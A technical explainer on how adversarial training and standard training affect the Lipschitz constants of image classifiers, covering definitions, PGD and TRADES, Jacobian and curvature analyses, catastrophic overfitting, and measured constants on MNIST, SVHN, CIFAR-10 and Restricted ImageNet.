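# Measured Lipschitz constants of adversarially trained and standardly trained networks

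## What a Lipschitz constant is and what adversarial training does

A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 5, moving the input by a distance of 1 from any starting point moves the output by at most 5. Machine learning researchers use the constant mainly to describe how sensitive a neural network is to small changes in its input.

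The networks are classifiers. Each is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and the margin is the gap between that logit and the next highest. A softmax function then usually turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

Interest in the Lipschitz constants of classifiers goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They found that a change too small to notice could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage than a chosen perturbation. One of their small networks had a test error of 1.64% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, yet chosen changes of about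 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network.

Szegedy and colleagues also proposed the link with Lipschitz constants. If a tiny change of input produces a large change of output, the layers in between must be stretching it, so they calculated how far each layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, could stretch its input. They noted that a small enough limit on the stretching rules out adversarial examples, but a large limit does not mean that they exist. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) still expect networks with smaller constants to withstand attacks better. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, does make networks harder to fool, but whether it also makes their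 Lipschitz constants smaller has to be measured.

### Attack radius, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The attack radius, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value at once by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

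Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs the inputs within a stated radius. A weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is, so a robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack.

### Global and local constants

The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

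L(f) = max over all x ≠ x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A network's global Lipschitz constant is the supremum, over all pairs of possible inputs, of the ratio of output change to input change. The supremum is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The possible inputs include arrays of pixels that don't look like anything, so a network can have a huge global constant because its output changes steeply where no real image lies.

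A local constant restricts the comparison to a region, typically the ball B of radius ε around a data point x. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, let both ends of the comparison roam over the region:

L(f, B) = max over u ≠ v in B of ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use a weaker condition. One end stays at the data point, and they apply the condition to each logit separately. Written for the whole output, the corresponding quantity is

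L(f, x, ε) = max over u ≠ x in B of ‖f(u) − f(x)‖ / ‖u − x‖

This is the version that matters for robustness at x, because an attack on x always starts from x. Yang and colleagues prove a simple case. Suppose that no logit changes faster than 1/r within distance r of x, and that the correct class's logit is at least 2 higher than every other. (They give the correct class the lowest score, but the argument is the same.) A perturbation of size r can then lower the correct logit by at most 1 and raise another by at most 1, so at worst they tie. The general rule, which divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, uses the same reasoning.

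The two local constants can differ a lot. Suppose a function of one variable is flat from the centre out to 90% of the radius r, then climbs with slope 10. Between two points on the slope, the ratio of output change to input change is 10. Between the centre and the edge, the output rises by 10 × 0.1r = r over a distance of r, so the ratio is 1. A paper that lets both points vary would report a constant ten times as large for this function as a paper that fixes one point at the centre.

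### The link with the Jacobian

The Jacobian J(u) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at the point u. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a small step. For a differentiable network on a ball, the constant with both ends free equals the largest Jacobian norm in that ball:

L(f, B) = max over u in B of ‖J(u)‖

The Lipschitz constant over a convex region equals the largest Jacobian norm in that region. Along a straight line between two points, each tiny step changes the output by at most that norm times the step's length, so the total change is at most the norm times the distance between the points. The constant can't be smaller than the norm, because a tiny step from the point where the norm is largest, in the direction that changes the output most, stretches by a factor as close to the norm as one likes. Convexity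 keeps the line inside the region, which is why *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes it as a condition. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) gives the same identity for the global constant, with the maximum over all inputs.

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks have kinks where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the identity still holds if, at a kink, one includes the Jacobians of the neighbouring smooth pieces and their weighted averages. They also point out that software can return the wrong slope. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library returns a slope of 2 at zero. The networks for which the identity could fail in this way make up a negligible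 share of all possible weight settings.

When one of the two points is fixed at x, the identity no longer holds in general, but the Lipschitz constant is still at least the Jacobian norm at x and at most the largest Jacobian norm in the ball.

The norm that limits an attack determines which norm of the gradient matters. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, then to a first approximation a single output changes most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own derivative's sign. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The ℓ1 norm therefore measures sensitivity to ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ2 norm measures sensitivity to ℓ2 attacks. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, the ℓ1 norm can be up to 28 times the ℓ2 norm. Dirksen and colleagues show that wide ReLU networks with random weights and no bias terms come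 close to this extreme. These networks' ℓ∞ constants grow with the number of inputs, while their ℓ2 constants grow only with its square root.

A network's measured Lipschitz constant also depends on whether the output is taken to be the logits or the probabilities. Luo and colleagues put the Lipschitz constant of the softmax at 1/2 in the ℓ2 norm, correcting the value of 1 in earlier literature. The constant for the probabilities is therefore at most half the constant for the same network's logits.

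### Three ways to train

Standard training minimises the loss on unmodified examples. The loss is a penalty, usually the cross-entropy, that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y:

minimise the average of loss(f(x), y)

Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst perturbed version within the attack radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

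minimise the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training relies on an attack to approximate it. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the ℓ∞ norm it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within distance ε of x.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
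4. Pull any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the network updates its weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training example. Mądry and colleagues used 40 rounds with steps of 0.01 on MNIST, at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used 7 rounds with steps of 2, at ε = 8. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step and needs less computation, but at large radii the networks they trained against it had no resistance to PGD.

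To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much higher losses. The researchers acknowledge that an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

TRADES, the variant that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty on how much the output changes within the attack radius:

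minimise the average of [loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x + δ))]

The penalty compares the network's output at x with its output at a nearby point and does not use the label. On a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, increasing the penalty's weight, 1/λ, from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Adversarial training substantially improves robustness. On MNIST, the standardly trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under FGSM. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. Adversarial training did less well on CIFAR-10, with 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for standard training, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With 1/λ = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6%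 under their own 20-step attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0% under the same attack.

None of the three objectives contains a Lipschitz constant. TRADES comes closest because it penalizes the change in output from the data point, but it doesn't divide that change by the distance. Adversarial training allows any change in output inside the ball as long as the loss stays low, which a network can achieve with a wide margin as well as with a gentle slope. Both methods directly constrain the network only within ε of the training examples, and the steepest slope, which determines the global constant, may well lie elsewhere.

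### Why exact values are rare

Finding the steepest point of a ReLU network means searching over patterns of on and off units. Each pattern that some input can produce gives its own Jacobian, and a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that calculating the global ℓ2 constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, by showing that any method for it would also solve a known hard problem (maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube). Jordan and Dimakis showed that the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants are hard even to approximate. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

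These hardness results concern the worst case, and it is still possible to compute exact values for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP, which uses whole-number variables to represent whether each ReLU is on or off, then solves the problem with an optimisation program. They did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) repeats both hardness results and presents LipMIP as the method that gives provably exact values for ReLU networks.

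Everyone else reports either a lower estimate or an upper bound. A lower estimate is at most the true constant. Examples are the ratio of output distance to input distance for any two inputs, and the Jacobian norm at any single point. An upper bound is at least the true constant, and the simplest one is the product of the operator norms of all the layers, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested. Methods that need more computation aim for tighter bounds. For example, LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, bounds the ℓ2 constant using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

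The upper bound can be more than a thousand times the lower estimate. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network with only two inputs, few enough to search on a fine grid, which gave a constant of about 17. The product of layer norms was 19,248, and their improved bound was 2,463. The product is so high because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens in practice. Searches can also underestimate the constant. Simulated annealing, a randomised search, found only 5.8 on the same network. For a ten-layer network on MNIST, the best lower estimate was about 108 and the product was 4.5 million.

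When comparing training methods, we can be sure which network has the smaller true constant only if its upper bound lies below the other network's lower estimate, and gaps this wide make that unlikely. A smaller lower estimate might just mean that the search did worse on that network, for instance because of gradient masking, where the gradients near an input are uninformative. Most comparisons therefore assume that the method errs by a similar factor on both networks.

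Papers attach the name "Lipschitz constant" to at least four different quantities:

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | Relation to the true constant |
|---|---|---|
| Search near data points | A search like PGD looks for the largest ratio of output change to input change around each test input; papers often average the results (the empirical local Lipschitz constant) | Lower estimate of the local constant around each input |
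| Norms of layers | Operator norm of each layer, reported singly or multiplied together | The product is an upper bound on the global constant; the norm of one layer is neither a bound nor an estimate |
| Certified bound | Optimisation over a simplified version of the network, as in LipSDP | Upper bound, global or local depending on the method |
| Exact value | Integer programming, as in the LipMIP method of Jordan and Dimakis | Equal to the local constant, for small networks and particular norms |

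## How adversarial training changes a network's sensitivity

At small attack radii, adversarial training approximately penalises the input gradient of the loss. It doesn't directly penalise the Lipschitz constant of the logits, and one can shrink without the other.

### The worst-case loss to first order

Over a short enough distance, the loss is nearly linear in the input. Moving the input by δ changes it by about δ · ∇ₓ loss, where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. As with any single output, the worst ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient:

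max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ≈ loss(f(x), y) + ε · ‖∇ₓ loss(f(x), y)‖₁

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the same result for attacks in any ℓp norm, using the dual norm of the gradient. To first order, adversarial training is therefore standard training plus a penalty of weight ε on the size of the loss gradient. If training averages the losses on the clean and attacked images, the weight is ε/2.

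Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the approximation with many small convolutional networks of the same design. Some were trained with an explicit gradient penalty, and others on images attacked with one step or with seven-step PGD. At matching strengths, the gradient penalty and the one-step attacks produced almost the same gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability, and the PGD networks were very similar. The average gradient norm alone nearly determined how vulnerable a network was, regardless of the training method.

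The test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, so this evidence applies to small radii, where a linear approximation is most likely to work. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. Sensitivity measured on training images can therefore underestimate sensitivity on new ones.

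### Loss gradients and logit gradients

By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a product of two factors:

∇ₓ loss = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The product is small if J is small, meaning the logits change slowly. It is also small if p is close to y, meaning the network already gives the true class nearly all the probability. The loss is then saturated, so the product can be small even when J is large.

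With two classes and a margin m in favour of the true class, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the formula becomes

‖∇ₓ loss‖₁ = ‖∇ₓ m‖₁ / (1 + eᵐ)

If the margin is 2 and its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 11, the loss gradient has a norm of 11/(1 + e²), or about 1.3. Multiplying all the logits by 5 raises the margin to 10 and its gradient norm to 55, but reduces the norm of the loss gradient to 55/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.0025. The network makes the same decisions and is exactly as easy to attack, yet its Lipschitz constant is five times larger and its loss gradient is about 500 times smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly note that rescaling the weights doesn't affect the decisions but changes the cross-entropy, and therefore how much damage an attack appears to do.

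So a small loss gradient doesn't prove that a network has a small Lipschitz constant. The first-order formula also underestimates the loss under attack in this example. If the network is linear, an attack with ε = 0.2 lowers the margin from 10 to 10 − 0.2 × 55 = −1 and raises the loss to 1.3, but the formula predicts a loss of about 0.0005. Full adversarial training would use the loss of 1.3, whereas a gradient penalty would add almost nothing to the loss. To keep the worst-case loss low in a linear network, the margin has to exceed ε times the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the logits by 5 doesn't help, because it multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 5.

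### A linear example

We can work out the effect of adversarial training exactly for a linear classifier. Let f(x) = w · x, where a positive output means class +1 and a negative output means class −1. If we treat f as the gap between two logits, the margin in favour of the true class y is y · f(x). The gradient is w everywhere, so the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖₁, and the worst ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁.

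Each example is the vector (1, 0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, multiplied by the example's label, +1 or −1. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, the attack radius. This is enough to reverse the sign of every weak feature, but it can only reduce the strong one from 1 to 0.8 in magnitude.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) analyse classifiers of this kind in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. They start from an earlier result that, in standard training on linearly separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the classes by the greatest ℓ2 distance. In this example, that direction matches the data's, w = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). The strong feature contributes 1 to the margin and the weak features together contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the margin is 2. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant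 is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. An attack that changes each feature by up to 0.2 can lower the margin by 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, to −0.2, so the classifier gets every attacked example wrong.

Adversarial training looks at the margin after the attack. For weights that aren't negative, that margin is

0.8 × (strong weight) − 0.1 × (sum of the weak weights)

Any weight on a weak feature reduces the attacked margin, so the best choice is to give these features zero weight. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, the attack has no effect at first, so the first update uses the clean example and makes every weight positive. The attack then changes each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, and later updates shrink the weak weights until they are negligible next to the strong one. Scaled to the same clean margin of 2, the result is w = (2, 0, …, 0), with an ℓ∞ constant of 2.

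| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the strong feature | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on each weak feature | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clean margin | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant | 11 | 2 |
| Margin under attack at ε = 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| ℓ2 Lipschitz constant | 1.41 | 2 |

The ℓ2 constant rises from 1.41 to 2. Standard training had already found the smallest possible ℓ2 constant for that margin, so any other direction would need a larger one. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks, at radii that leave the data separable, converges to the same direction as standard training, but faster. For a linear classifier, it therefore ends with the same ratio of Lipschitz constant to margin as standard training, in every norm.

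The clean margin of 2 in the table was a choice, and training itself doesn't stop there. Li and colleagues prove that if ε is small enough for a linear classifier to get every attacked example right (below 1 in this example), the adversarial loss has no finite minimum. Scaling up a set of weights that already works always lowers the loss a little further. The same is true of standard training. Without regularisation, the weights keep growing under both methods for as long as training lasts, and the Lipschitz constants grow with them. Only the direction of the weights converges, which fixes the ratio of constant to margin at 5.5 for standard training and 1 for adversarial training. (For ℓ∞ attacks, Li and colleagues rely on an approximation argument, using norms that come close to ℓ∞.)

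The raw constant can even be larger after adversarial training. At ε = 0.95, the attacked margin in the example is 0.05 times the strong weight, so an attacked margin of 2 requires a strong weight of 40. The ℓ∞ constant is then 40, compared with 11 for a standardly trained classifier with the same training loss, even though the ratio of constant to margin is still 1. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with four data points in two dimensions and ℓ2 attacks at 95% of the largest possible margin. The norm of the weights, which is the ℓ2 constant of a linear classifier, grew much faster under adversarial training than under standard training, although the adversarial run used steps one-tenth as large.

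When the attack radius is so large that no linear classifier can withstand every attack, the adversarial loss has a finite minimum. Li and colleagues show that adversarial training is then equivalent to standard training with a penalty on the norm of the weights. For ℓ∞ attacks that norm is ‖w‖₁, which is the classifier's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, so adversarial training penalizes that constant directly.

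### The Jacobian of a deep network

A deep ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, use this to extend the linear argument to these networks. If the whole attack ball lies inside one such region, then f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian, and the largest change in the logits is exactly ε times the operator norm of J(x). Penalizing this change therefore penalizes the operator norm of the Jacobian at each training example.

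They also show that PGD finds this norm in the same way as the power method, a standard procedure for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. For ℓ2 attacks it works like this:

1. Start with a random direction in input space.
2. Multiply it by J, which corresponds to a forward pass through the network.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, which corresponds to a backward pass.
4. Rescale to the allowed length and return to step 2.

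Each round turns the perturbation further towards the direction that J stretches most. One round usually doesn't turn it far enough, and Roth and colleagues use this to explain why networks trained on single-step attacks often fail against attacks with many steps.

The theorem requires the ball to lie inside one linear region, the attack's step size to be infinitely large, and the attack to maximise a norm of the change in the logits. The last condition rules out the usual form of adversarial training, which uses cross-entropy. A network can reduce cross-entropy by becoming more confident, but it can't reduce a penalty on the change in its logits that way. The theorem is closer to TRADES, which also compares the outputs at two points, although TRADES compares probabilities rather than logits. Whether ordinary adversarial training shrinks J has to be measured.

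Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, using cross-entropy loss for the adversarial version. Standard training gave 93.5% clean accuracy, and adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks of radius 1.75 gave 83.6%. For 200 test images and their attacked versions, they calculated the singular values of the Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions. Adversarial training reduced these values substantially. Farther from a test image, the largest singular value, which is the Jacobian's ℓ2 operator norm, became large in the standardly trained network but stayed low in the adversarially trained one up to about the training radius.

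A third network, trained with a direct penalty on the norm of the Jacobian at the data, was as robust as the adversarially trained one. A fourth, trained with a penalty on the operator norm of each layer, lost even more clean accuracy (81.5%) but had almost the same singular values as the standardly trained network.

This is good evidence that adversarial training makes J smaller near the data and doesn't merely saturate the loss. However, the singular values are for the last hidden layer, not the logits. The final layer multiplies the hidden values by its own weights, which could cancel some of the reduction if they are larger. Roth and colleagues also don't compare the singular values with the margins, and the ratio between the two determined robustness in the linear example.

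The effect of adversarial training on sensitivity appears to be local. Roth and colleagues added noise to test images and counted how many units stayed on. More units stayed on after adversarial training, which suggests that the linear regions around the images had grown. Adversarial training made no difference around random points in input space, which look nothing like images. The global Lipschitz constant therefore need not fall when the network becomes smoother around the data.

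### Curvature

The size of the Jacobian at a data point is a poor estimate of the local Lipschitz constant if the Jacobian is much larger a short distance away. Curvature measures how quickly a gradient changes with position. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) estimated the curvature of the loss by dividing the difference between its gradients at x and at a nearby point by the distance between the two points. They avoided exact second derivatives because those describe only an infinitesimal neighbourhood. The logits of a ReLU network, for instance, have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, however sharply the slope changes between linear regions.

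A standardly trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, received 20 more epochs (passes through the training data) of training on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply. The same happened on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

The network's accuracy under different attacks is consistent with a flatter loss. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the original network scored 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it scored 61.0% and 56.9%. If the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at the starting point gives almost the best direction for the whole attack, so PGD's 19 further steps add little.

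Curvature can also make a network less robust when the gradient at x stays the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function and derive a lower bound on the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error:

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

Here g is the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient at x, ν is the largest curvature in any direction, and c is how far the loss must rise before the network makes a mistake. If g = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound on how far an attacker must move the input approaches 1 as ν approaches zero, but is only 0.5 when ν = 4.

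To test whether low curvature alone produces robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the change in the loss gradient and no adversarial examples. The ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. On a larger network, the penalty gave 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. An attack that doesn't use gradients was no more successful than PGD against the larger network, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the result. Reducing curvature seems to provide most of the robustness that adversarial training does. The researchers suggest that the remaining gap may come from effects beyond second order or from their choice of settings.

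Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, look at the whole attack ball instead of one small step. They define the local linearity error γ as the largest gap between the true loss and its first-order prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · ∇ₓ loss(x)|

The loss under attack can't exceed loss(x) + ε‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x), where γ(ε, x) is the largest error of the first-order approximation within the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. If both the gradient and γ are small, no perturbation in the ball can raise the loss by much.

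A network's loss can have low curvature even if its logits have a large Lipschitz constant. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the vector of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The middle factor goes to zero as the network becomes certain of one class, so a confident network can have low loss curvature around an image even if J is large, just as it can have a small loss gradient. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalizing a bound on the curvature of the network's outputs, which isn't reduced by making a prediction more confident.

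### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training does not always make the loss more linear. When each training attack takes only one step, a network can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining accurate under the single-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that it also affects other fast forms of adversarial training, including FGSM with a random starting step and "free" adversarial training. Stopping training before the collapse leaves the network less robust than it could be.

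Qin and colleagues measured local linearity in versions of a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. They also tested each version with a strong attack that tries every wrong class in turn. The values of γ were measured on the training images and are given only to the nearest order of magnitude.

| PGD steps in training | Linearity error γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
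|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The networks with one and two training steps had no robustness, and their linearity errors were about a hundred times larger. Increasing the number of steps from 4 to 16 made almost no difference.

A one-dimensional example helps explain the failure, which is a case of gradient masking. Suppose that the loss climbs steeply from x, peaks halfway to the edge of the attack ball, and is low again at the edge. A single step of length ε jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low, so training on that point does not correct the high loss at the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak.

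A large γ implies a large local Lipschitz constant. Suppose γ is 10. Then for some perturbation, the true change in the loss and the first-order prediction differ by 10, so at least one of them has a size of 5 or more. Cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any logit, so a change of 5 in the loss requires some logit to change by at least 2.5. At a radius of 8/255, the local constant is therefore at least 2.5/(8/255), or about 80, with both inputs and logits measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The same calculation with γ = 0.1 gives a minimum of only 0.8, and the true constant could be far higher.

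Training a network to keep the linearity error γ small may also remedy the problem. Qin and colleagues did this using only two steps to search for the worst point. Their network reached 44.5% robust accuracy under their strongest attack, while ordinary adversarial training with two steps reached 0%. Its linearity error was similar to that of a network trained with 20 PGD steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) likewise penalises the gap between the loss and its linear approximation to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

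*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* uses a different penalty, GradAlign, which encourages the gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy to point in the same direction. GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting and narrows the gap to multi-step training, but it slows training. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), adding random noise to the images prevents catastrophic overfitting even without a penalty, because it makes the loss more linear around each image rather than because it makes the training data more varied.

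## Searching for the largest output change near data points

One way to estimate a local Lipschitz constant is to search near an image for the point where the output changes most relative to the distance from the image. In 2020 Yang and colleagues ran this search on networks they had trained with standard training, adversarial training and several related methods. They first published the results as *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, then revised them for *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The figures below are the revised ones unless otherwise noted.

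### How the search works

For each test input x, the search looks for a point x′ within ℓ∞ distance ε that makes this ratio as large as possible:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any single pixel value. Suppose a network with three classes gives the outputs (8, 3, 1) for an image, and (5, 5, 2) after a perturbation that changes pixels by up to 0.031. The outputs change by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 in total, so the ratio is 6/0.031, or about 194.

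The procedure closely resembles PGD, except that it climbs the ratio instead of the loss and never looks at the label:

1. Start at a point x′ close to x. (At x itself the ratio is 0/0.)
2. Calculate the gradient of the ratio with respect to x′.
3. Move x′ by a step of ε/5 in the direction that raises the ratio.
4. Pull x′ back if it has left the ball of radius ε, and return to step 2, for ten steps in total.
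5. Record the ratio, and average the recorded ratios over all the test inputs.

The search gives the empirical local Lipschitz constant, which Yang and colleagues define using the largest ratio in the ball. They don't say where the search starts, or whether it keeps the largest ratio it finds or only the last one. The starting point is probably random, since they report the constant twice for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, with identical clean accuracies, and the two values for each network differ by up to 1%.

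Each recorded ratio is a lower bound on the true constant around that input, and the size of the gap is unknown. Finding the maximum would be hard even if the network were linear inside the ball. The ratio would then depend only on the direction of the perturbation, and its maximum would lie at a corner of the ball, where every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the ball has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and ten gradient steps can easily end at a good corner that isn't the best one.

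The average also doesn't show how high the worst input's ratio is. If 99 images out of 100 have a ratio of 20 and the last has a ratio of 600, the average is 25.8, which suggests a smooth network. The tables of Yang and colleagues contain only averages, so we can't tell how much the ratios vary between images. We have some reason to expect wide variation, because *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which calculates guaranteed upper bounds instead of searching, reports that the local constants of different inputs differ more as the region around each input shrinks.

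### Logits or probabilities

Yang and colleagues describe f only as the function underlying the classifier, which could mean the logits or the probabilities. The choice matters because using probabilities limits the ratio. Two lists of probabilities each sum to 1, so the total difference between them can't exceed 2. At the edge of the ball, the ratio is then at most 2/ε, which is 20 for the MNIST radius of 0.1, about 65 for a radius of 0.031, and 400 for a radius of 0.005.

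All five standardly trained networks have averages above these ceilings. If f output probabilities, averages this high would require points well inside the ball, where the denominator is smaller. The highest average, 32,228.51 at a radius of 0.005, would require points within about 0.00006 of the image, but each step of the search is 0.001 long. So f almost certainly outputs logits rather than probabilities.

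Logits are unbounded, so the measured constant depends partly on their scale, which can change without affecting any decision. But using logits also makes the constant easier to interpret, because multiplying it by the attack radius gives the total change in the logits that it implies at the edge of the ball. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it can't fall by more than that total.

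### Standard and adversarial training compared

Yang and colleagues compared networks on four image datasets. For MNIST, they used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a larger one with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they used a 40-layer wide residual network. For Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, they shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and used a 50-layer residual network. They measured the constants on test images, and each dataset has at least 10,000 of these.

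The table gives each network's measured constant, with its robust accuracy under 10-step PGD in brackets. The TRADES networks were trained with a penalty weight of 6.

| Images and network | ε | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 67.25 (59.8%) | 8.84 (97.2%) | 2.87 (93.7%) |
| MNIST, larger | 0.1 | 23.06 (86.0%) | 6.09 (98.0%) | 1.36 (98.7%) |
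| SVHN | 0.031 | 149.82 (2.7%) | 16.51 (54.2%) | 5.20 (58.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 425.71 (0.0%) | 26.23 (43.5%) | 13.05 (48.6%) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 32,228.51 (7.9%) | 287.97 (82.3%) | 200.90 (82.1%) |

Adversarial training gave the smaller constant in all five cases. The reduction was about 4-fold on the larger MNIST network, 8-fold on the smaller one, 9-fold on SVHN, 16-fold on CIFAR-10 and 112-fold on Restricted ImageNet.

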